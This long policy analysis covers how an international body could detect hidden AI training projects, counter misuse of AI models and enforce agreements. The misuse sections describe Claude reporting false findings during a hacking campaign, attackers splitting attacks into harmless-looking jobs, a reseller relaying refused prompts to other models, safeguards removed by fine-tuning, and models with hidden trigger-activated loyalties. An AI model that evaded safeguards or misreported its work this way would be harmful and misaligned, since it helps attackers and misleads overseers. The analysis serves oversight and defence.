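Trade records can reveal an undeclared project before its data centre is built. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions where chip imports surge far beyond what the declared data centres need. As a precedent, they describe Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks on buyers of military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But customs data would not cover chips made and used in the same country, so the method would become less useful in China as its own chip industry grows.

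Even very small purchases sometimes show up in public documents. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that, in Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. No satellite could detect 56 chips, but investigators could find these because outsiders could read the contracts. A secret project would presumably keep its purchases out of such contracts.

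Banks could report unusual payments for AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. One such laundering report in the early 2010s uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million, according to Wasil and colleagues. At about $30,000 each, 1,000 H100 chips cost about $30 million. A payment that large would be conspicuous for an unknown company but routine for a large technology firm or a defence ministry.

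Renting would cost much less. At $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4 million. The project would depend on someone else's data centre, so inspectors would be more likely to learn about it from the operator than from a bank.

### Staff and whistleblowers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. An oversight body could look for similar signs in AI, such as a group of leading researchers leaving their jobs at about the same time and not reappearing elsewhere. Only two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher drafted both, each with different colleagues.

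This evidence would be weaker for AI than it was for fission. AI companies already keep much of their work secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined one. A project that adapts an existing model may not need famous researchers. Systematically monitoring scientists' careers would also be an unpleasant policy for a democracy, even if the body used only public information.

A whistleblower, such as an engineer on the project, could reveal where the chips are, what the project is for and who ordered it, none of which a satellite image can show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. Interviews are harder to use for undeclared projects, however, because inspectors have no staff list for a site they don't know about, so someone would have to come to them.

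Money may persuade some people to report what they know. Under an American programme for reporting financial fraud, informants receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. The Senate has approved the same share for reports of chip smuggling. When Merrill Lynch paid $415 million over its misuse of customers' funds, three whistleblowers received $83 million of it. Wasil and colleagues also recommend anonymous channels, legal support and protection across borders. They count contractors and local residents as insiders, since they too may notice something suspicious.

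But an informant at a bank risks their career, while one in a secret military project may risk prison or worse. A government can also watch its staff and block their contact with outsiders. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a company or a criminal group than a project run by a repressive state. Small groups are also hard to expose this way because they may have few members, all of whom may share the group's aims.

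A body that pays for tips would also receive false ones, some from companies or governments trying to make trouble for a rival. It would need other evidence before acting on any tip.

### Intelligence agencies and challenge inspections

An oversight body could not intercept communications or recruit spies, but its members could pass on what their agencies find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, intercepted network traffic probably would not reveal much by itself. During training, chips constantly exchange data inside the building, but traffic to and from the outside is modest and irregular. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals may be better at exposing an underground site. However, someone has to place them near the suspected facility, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

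Only a few governments have powerful intelligence agencies, and those governments would decide what the body learned. The United States might report a suspicious site in China but not one in a friendly country. The body could reduce this problem by treating such reports as leads to investigate. Once it had a location, its own staff could buy satellite images, check trade records and ask the host government to explain the building. They could then present this evidence to other members without revealing how the intelligence agency found the site.

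If the explanation was unsatisfactory, a challenge inspection could resolve the question. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, so inspectors could prove a violation by counting the chips, without knowing what the chips had been computing.

These inspections are a poor way to search, because inspectors need an address and permission to enter. A delay of a few days might let the owner remove the chips or the finished model, and inspecting a military site would raise fears of spying. After several inspections that found nothing, a government might refuse the next one. The body would therefore have to choose its targets carefully, and how well it could do so would depend on how often its other methods raise false alarms.

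### Screening 10,000 sites for two violators

Suppose a body screens 10,000 sites, of which two are illicit. Its method detects an illicit site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. Both rates sound good, but the expected results are:

- True alarms: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- False alarms: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100

A flagged site would therefore have less than a 2 per cent chance of being illicit, and few governments would agree to 100 intrusive inspections to find two violators.

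Suppose the body then checks the flagged sites with a second method that has the same error rates and whose errors are independent of the first method's. About 1.6 true alarms and one false alarm would remain. Inspectors could visit all of those sites and would find a violation at more than half of them.

The second check also lowers the chance of catching any one illicit site from 90 to 81 per cent, because a site must now fail both tests to be inspected. If the body instead inspected every site that failed either test, it would catch 99 per cent of violators but have about 200 false alarms.

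Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *How to Catch a GPU* treats satellite images and electricity records as independent, since a building that looks normal may still have unusual power use. That is a good reason to use both to find disguised buildings. But a cryptocurrency mine can have both heavy cooling and constant power demand, so it might trigger both alarms. If half of the 100 false alarms came from such sites, about 50 would remain after the second check. Records of AI chip purchases would be a better second test for a suspected mine, because the specialised machines that mine bitcoin are not AI chips.

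The number of sites to consider also depends on what the agreement prohibits. A body checking only sites above 10 MW would have to consider roughly 1,000 known data centres, plus factories and other buildings that resemble them. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 MW, and an undeclared one might be in any of the far more numerous ordinary buildings that use a similar amount of power.

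### Smaller projects every year

The strictest proposed ban on new models starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for each chip, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site with 1,000 H100s needs about 1 MW, a tenth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The table gives the same calculation for sites of other sizes.

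| H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a much larger scale | 7 hours | 29 days |

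A ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because a project would need a site near or above the 10 MW limit to finish within a year. At 10²⁴, the body would have to find sites that look like hospitals from above. Inspectors who check electricity records every three months could also discover the 29-day run only after it had ended and someone had copied the model elsewhere. They would have a better chance of finding the project while it was still buying chips and preparing the building.

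A developer could also split a large training run across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of facilities with 5,000 chips each that train one model together. Each facility would need about 5 MW, so it could be below the limit even if the whole project was well above it. Honest developers would probably still prefer a few large data centres, but someone breaking an agreement would have a reason to accept the inconvenience.

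Over time, even large projects will need fewer chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. A site with 10,000 chips would probably have cooling towers, while 370 chips would fit in four containers.

Bengio and colleagues cite the threefold estimate for AI performance in general, with a range from twofold to sixfold. After three years, the project would still need 1,250 chips at the twofold rate but only 46 at the sixfold rate. The computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may not fall at the same rate as for others, but even at the twofold rate, a site that satellites could probably find at the start would probably be too small for them to find three years later.

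The same change makes hidden chips more dangerous over time. After three years of threefold annual improvement, 1,000 chips that inspectors missed at the start could do work that takes 27,000 today. Lowering the thresholds would leave inspectors searching for ever smaller sites, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some research.

### Judging a whole country

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since no single source can prove that a country has no secret programme. Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency reaches a conclusion about every country under its safeguards by comparing the country's declarations with inspection results, trade data, published research, satellite images and information from other governments. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what countries report and to plan inspections.

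The analysts also work out how that country could obtain material for a weapon, given its mines, plants and expertise, and they look for signs of each step. An odd purchase may mean nothing by itself, but it becomes more worrying if the equipment would fill a gap in the country's known nuclear programme and satellite images show new construction at a suitable site. For countries that have accepted broader inspection rights, the agency can conclude that it found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. It words this carefully because failing to find a secret programme does not prove that none exists.

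An AI body could work in much the same way. Suppose a country has bought or made 500,000 AI chips, but its declared data centres contain only 480,000. Smuggling, breakdowns and poor records might explain the missing 20,000. If electricity use has also risen near a military base and a group of chip engineers has moved there, the body would have good reason to ask questions. To avoid suspicion, the government would have to falsify its trade, power and employment records so that they all agreed.

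This approach would work best against large government projects. The 1,000 chips needed to break the strictest ban in a month are 0.2 per cent of that country's stock, well within ordinary bookkeeping error. A private group could therefore hide in a country whose government was cooperating fully and whose overall numbers looked fine.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence that an AI body would lack. Handling uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles on surfaces, which inspectors can collect with a cloth and analyse. Training a model leaves nothing comparable in the room, and the owner can erase the computers. Making material for a bomb also requires specialised plants, whereas a chip used in a secret project could do ordinary commercial work before and after. So the method of combining evidence would work fairly well for AI, but it would give inspectors less certainty.

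### The secret project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to estimate how large a secret government project could be. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The two countries would control the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect.

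*Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and manufacturers' customer records should lead to many of the others. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Kokotajlo's similar claim that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. By comparison, Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, or 78 per cent of its total. Governments with access to sales records should do better, but the higher figures depend on honest records from manufacturers and both governments.

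A commenter in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate, which concerns a Chinese project that begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. By this estimate, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if the United States carried out its side competently. This is an 80 per cent interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

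*Introducing Plan A* says that the United States could account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, which makes the estimate sound more reassuring than it is. The estimated hidden share is 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power. Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world total. If that proportion stayed the same, the hidden computing power would be about 14 per cent of China's total.

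It would also be a lot of computing. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median in the discussion is 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance of detection. The group says many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Despite these numbers, the AI Futures Project expects a secret project to fail, because the open projects would have far more computing power. *Introducing Plan A* says the secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and gain a decisive advantage. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the scenario as giving the secret project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. The reader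 objects that China might benefit even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States.

The calculation also depends on what the secret project can learn from others. The scenario would require companies to publish their research, so a hidden team could copy their methods. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the scenario replies that publishing spreads methods but not chips. The agreement would therefore heavily limit progress in algorithms and let open projects improve mainly by using more chips. If that limit failed and the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, work that takes a million chips today would take 1,000 in a little over six years. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that an agreement between countries that distrust each other would become impossible once academic-grade hardware was enough to train a dangerous AI.

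A secret project could enable misuse without winning a race to superintelligence. A government that wanted a model to attack power grids would need one that other countries could not defend against, but it would not have to overtake the leading developers. At the efficiency assumed above, even the low estimate of 200,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The open projects might have better models by then, and defenders could use them to find and repair weaknesses, but the secret project could still do serious damage before they finished.

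## Misuse of models that are already built

Most people who want to misuse AI can use a hosted model, download an open-weight one or steal the weights of a closed one. They don't need hundreds of thousands of chips or a government willing to hide them, as a secret project like the one in *AI 2040* would. To stop this misuse, an oversight body would have to work through the companies that build, host and release models.

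### Hacking with hosted models

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

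People chose the targets, and the group's software then divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

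Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but the estimate doesn't show how much more the group achieved than it would have with human hackers. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic could see only what passed through its own model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills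 to carry out sophisticated attacks.

It picked these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. A larger sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of these accounts, or about 560, were used to make offensive tools such as malware. The sample leaves out similar accounts that went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many there were.

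### Help with weapons

Finding out whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon is much harder, because nobody can ethically run that experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a safer substitute in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous content. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work.

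Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

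This is only partly reassuring, because just nine people finished the core tasks and the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Still, it supports the view of Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, that a model can do well on biology tests yet be of little use to a novice.

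Trained scientists already have the skills the novices lacked. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes five biology cases from Anthropic's 2026 account, involving working scientists in state-supported research programmes. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous form of bird flu.

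Anthropic could not be sure what the research was for, because the same experiment may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". Testing whether a model helps novices would not resolve cases like these.

Anthropic has changed its safeguards in response. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* reports that the safeguards on older models, such as Claude Opus 4, were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. The company says its latest models refuse a much wider range of biology questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. This probably makes misuse by experts harder, but it must also inconvenience some well-intentioned scientists.

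AI can help with conventional weapons too. According to The Tribune, a group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket, which it then test-fired. The test appears to have failed. The group still needed a rocket and a launch site, but AI apparently helped it get much further with the software than it could have on its own.

### Testing models and their safeguards

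An oversight body could require developers to test, before releasing a model, what it can do with its safeguards off and how hard those safeguards are to bypass. The results should determine how strong the safeguards must be. For example, a model that cannot help anyone attack a power grid does not need elaborate safeguards against requests for that help.

A safeguard can look strong in a test and still fail against someone persistent. Suppose it stops 99 per cent of attempts to get a particular kind of dangerous help, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

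1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If the developer bans the user after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Testers therefore need to measure both how often the model refuses and how quickly the developer notices a suspicious user. They also need to imitate whole campaigns, because the espionage group succeeded with requests that looked harmless individually.

AI security institutes already do some of this testing, but mostly through voluntary agreements, and a bad result does not stop a release. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) conclude that self-governance by AI developers is not enough. Small and medium-sized companies told them that misuse of their products was rarely a top priority and that they felt much less equipped to deal with it than the large developers did.

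Boulanin and colleagues call this a collective action problem. A company that refuses more requests may lose customers to one that refuses fewer, so it has a reason to want every company held to the same minimum. They recommend that international organisations help states coordinate and pool resources for testing. Shared testing would especially help governments that could not afford their own institute. It would also be much less intrusive than inspecting data centres, since a hosted model can stay on the developer's computers throughout.

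### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the usual arrangement was inadequate. Outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

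That argument is mainly about loss of control. For misuse by customers, the final version matters more because it is the one they use. But many of the safeguards are outside the model, in monitoring software and the decisions of staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Someone inside the company can check things that a tester with an ordinary account cannot, such as whether the monitoring covers every product and whether anyone reads the alerts.

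Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping its promise. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting company.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which called for less than Altman promised.

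More than 100 researchers and other specialists have set out conditions for making such evaluations credible in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, evaluators should control what they publish, disclose how much access they had, and have no other significant business with the company. Their pay should not depend on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for its evaluation work.

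Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

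An oversight body could turn these promises into obligations. It could pay the evaluators from a common fund, assign them to companies, and give them a right to interview staff without a manager present. It could also require companies to respond to the evaluators' findings before a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. At present, nothing requires a company to delay a model because an embedded evaluator is worried about it.

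### Banned users who come back

Even when a developer catches and bans someone, the ban may not last. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to research ways of making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in a country where Claude is not available. The reseller routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin. If Claude refused a prompt, the reseller's system automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.

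Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay. The operator returned within days under new identities, and within weeks Claude was again helping to edit papers about the same research.

In the earlier example, a user who could make only ten attempts before a ban had about a 10 per cent chance of success. With ten accounts, the same user gets 100 attempts, and the chance goes back up to 63 per cent. Developers that shared reports of abuse could stop a banned user from moving to the next company. The reports would need to include information that is harder to change than a name, such as payment details, network addresses and descriptions of how the person works.

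Anthropic already shares some of this information with other companies and with governments. An oversight body could make reporting routine, include developers from countries that rarely cooperate, and give wrongly accused users a way to appeal. Without an appeal, an innocent researcher could lose access to every major model because of one company's mistake.

Reports of misuse linked to governments would be harder to share. Anthropic links some of its cases to Russia, China and Iran. If the body sent every report to all its members, a hacking group's own government could learn how the developer had caught the group. The body might therefore have to circulate technical warnings that let companies recognise an attack without revealing who was behind it or how the developer detected it.

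### Checks on customers

Developers could also find out who their customers are before giving them the most dangerous capabilities. A biologist might have to show that they work at a real laboratory before a model answers certain questions. The developer could then refuse everyone else without hindering legitimate research. However, this would not have stopped the scientists in Anthropic's cases, some of whom probably had genuine credentials.

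Criminals can also use someone else's identity. Anthropic found that hackers had stolen a company's access key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company had passed whatever checks applied. Resellers cause a similar problem unless they have to check their own customers, so a common standard would need to cover them too.

Cloud companies could do the same kind of checks on people who rent chips to run or modify an open-weight model. They know who pays and how many chips the customer uses, but usually not what the chips are used for. A rule that covered only large orders would miss the modifications that matter here, which can cost a few thousand dollars or much less. Someone with a good home computer may not need to rent chips at all.

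For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order are a better place to check. They can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and ask who wants it and why. These checks work whichever model the customer used, including a stolen or open-weight one with no safeguards left. They also address a step that is difficult even with AI, since participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues often asked for the wrong genetic material.

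But a customer needs only one DNA supplier that does not check orders, perhaps in another country, and could split a suspicious order among several that do. An international standard would therefore add something national rules cannot. An AI oversight body would have no natural authority over DNA companies, so it would have to agree the standard with health authorities and biosecurity regulators. It might help most by telling them which kinds of orders AI models are making easier to design.

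### Theft and copying

As closed models improve, thieves have more reason to steal their weights. An oversight body could require developers to limit who can copy the weights, have several people approve any transfer, and hire outsiders to try to break in.

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their systems. If a model takes up one terabyte and a connection can carry only one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than 11 days. This gives the developer time to notice the theft, unless the thief can carry the model out on a hard drive. A common standard would help because a thief will choose the company with the weakest security, so one careless developer could undo the efforts of the others.

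A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic detected more than 151 million exchanges of this kind from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026. Anthropic blamed people connected to the Chinese company Alibaba for the largest operation.

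That is about 470 exchanges a day for each account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. The copy may not have the original's safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it. Shared abuse reports could also help here, because several developers might each see part of the same operation.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and the model's safeguards are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes. Anyone who tests an open-weight model before release should therefore assume that misusers will have a version without safeguards.

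Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, although the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. If testers found such a skill in a new closed model, their warning would still be valuable, because software companies could use those months to fix security flaws that the new models can find. Four months would not be long enough to prepare for most biological threats.

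An oversight body could ask developers to host a model for a while before publishing its weights, so they could see how people misused it while it was still possible to withdraw it. The body could also forbid the release of models that fail a test. Comparing each model with those already in circulation would make sense, since blocking one would achieve little if people could download another just as dangerous.

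Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could backfire. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI, so for much of the world open-weight models are the main way to have AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where it is harder to see what they are doing. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

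This is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increase serious misuse. How office workers secretly use chatbots is a poor guide to what terrorists would do. It is also unclear how much restrictions would reduce visibility, since nobody monitors models that people have already downloaded.

Gomes also notes that closed models have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. In one experiment, researchers removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, however, OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer submits, refuse them, and stop serving the modified model.

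Gomes proposes instead to let the weights circulate and put the controls in the chips. Chips would generate proof of what they were running, jobs without such proof would get only limited computing power, and an international body would oversee the system. But removing safeguards takes so little computing power that the limit would have to be extremely low. As Gomes acknowledges, millions of existing chips also lack these functions.

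His argument is more convincing against broad restrictions than against narrow ones. Blocking the release of only the few models that would add a severe new danger would leave poorer countries with almost everything they have now. But every country with a capable developer would have to apply the rule, because people everywhere could download a model released in any one of them. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an agreement without China would leave most of this problem unsolved.

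### Misuse by a developer's own people

Employees and executives may have access to a model months before the public does, and without the safeguards that apply to customers. A single employee might use it to steal money or help a foreign government. The company has strong reasons to prevent this, and an inspector who checks its internal security would share that goal.

A company's leaders are harder to guard against. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few executives, officials or military commanders could use AI to seize power. They might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers. Executives might also train models to be secretly loyal to them and then sell those models to the government. This would require AI far more capable than that of 2025, although researchers have already built small models with a hidden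 goal that they act on only when a particular signal appears.

Outside inspectors could see some signs of such a plan. They could ask for records of who used the unrestricted models, how much computing power each internal project received, and who approved it. They could check that no one, including the chief executive, can act alone to switch off safeguards or delete these records. With access to the training data and code, they could also look for attempts to build a hidden loyalty into a model.

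Inspectors would be much less likely to notice a conversation that was never recorded. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, particularly if a company's technology is far ahead of its overseers'. An inspector who does not know the signal that activates a hidden goal may test the model thousands of times and see nothing wrong.

Measures against outside misuse can also make this danger worse. Restricting the most capable hacking model to a few trusted people keeps it from criminals but gives those people an advantage over everyone else. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, which is difficult to do while keeping them from people who would misuse them. One compromise would be to give the same restricted access to a few organisations that would notice and object if one of them abused it.

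If a head of government is misusing the model, national inspectors may have to obey that person. International evaluators would be more independent, but the government could still expel them. Expelling them would at least be a visible warning, whereas quietly replacing a domestic official might not be.

### What experts think would work

There is little direct evidence on how much any of these measures reduces misuse, so researchers have asked experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 specialists about 27 measures that developers could take. The table shows how many agreed that a measure would effectively reduce risk. Each range covers four areas of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons and other threats to public safety, and discrimination.

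| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of the developer's testing | 63–83% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering what users ask and what models answer | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

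Almost two-thirds of the experts also put independent audits among their ten preferred measures. But only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and they may be more worried about AI than the rest. Just six worked in industry and twelve specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The survey is two years old and predates the AI-run hacking campaigns.

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. An international body would struggle to guarantee these conditions. The percentages are therefore the experts' opinions of how well the measures could work, and they would probably be lower for a voluntary scheme or one that a powerful government refused to join.

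*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, from late 2025, that asked 272 experts how likely serious harm is. The experts answered over three rounds and could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21 per cent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

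The experts still put the chance above 10 per cent if companies and governments adopted what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, so they apparently expected much of the danger to remain. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

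## Acting on a violation, and when that deters

There is no competent regulator above governments of the kind that Uuk and colleagues asked their experts to assume. An oversight body that finds a hidden data centre will usually have to persuade governments to act, and their response could range from a private question to an air strike.

Few proposals say much about how to act on a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* examines only the technical checks and treats the institution that penalises violations as a separate part of an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds few concrete enforcement proposals likely to change what major powers do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is more specific than most.

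### Private questions and public reports

The mildest response is to ask the suspected country for an explanation, which any member can do under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Asking privately lets a government correct an honest mistake without embarrassment, but it also alerts a guilty one that it is under suspicion.

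If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a member country may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This should prevent anyone from driving away with a thousand chips, but someone could still send a copy of a model over the internet. The articles on inspections and disputes also set no deadline for the council's decision, which requires consensus.

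Publishing a finding is the strongest step many bodies could take alone. The director or governing board would decide whether to publish, and the report could appear within days. It would give other governments, customers and investors a reason to act without waiting for a vote.

The draft by Scher and colleagues could put informants at risk, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. If either country were suspected of a violation, its government would see the evidence against it. The draft includes a promise to protect informants' identities, but a government might be able to work out who they were from what they had reported.

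### Cutting off trade, chips and cloud services

In the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues, the international organisation would respond to a violation by withdrawing the country's certificate. Any trade restrictions that other countries had already written into law could then take effect at once. Without such laws, each government would have to decide separately, which could take months or longer. A national regulator could act faster against a single company, and Trager and colleagues list this speed as one advantage of leaving enforcement to national regulators.

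Cloud companies can act even faster. They can close an account within minutes, on their own initiative or on a government's order. This stops the customer's work immediately, but it only affects projects that rent chips from them.

The governments that export chips would decide whether to ban sales to the violator, and they could stop new shipments within days. The ban would take much longer to have an effect because the violator would keep the chips it already had. A secret project on the scale described in *AI 2040* might already have all the chips it needed.

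Governments could also take chips out of use. The council in the draft agreement may require a violator to give up hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut power to its chips from a single point. It adds that governments could halt all production of advanced chips as a last resort, because so few factories make them. But halting production would hurt every country's AI industry, so governments would be reluctant to do it over one violator.

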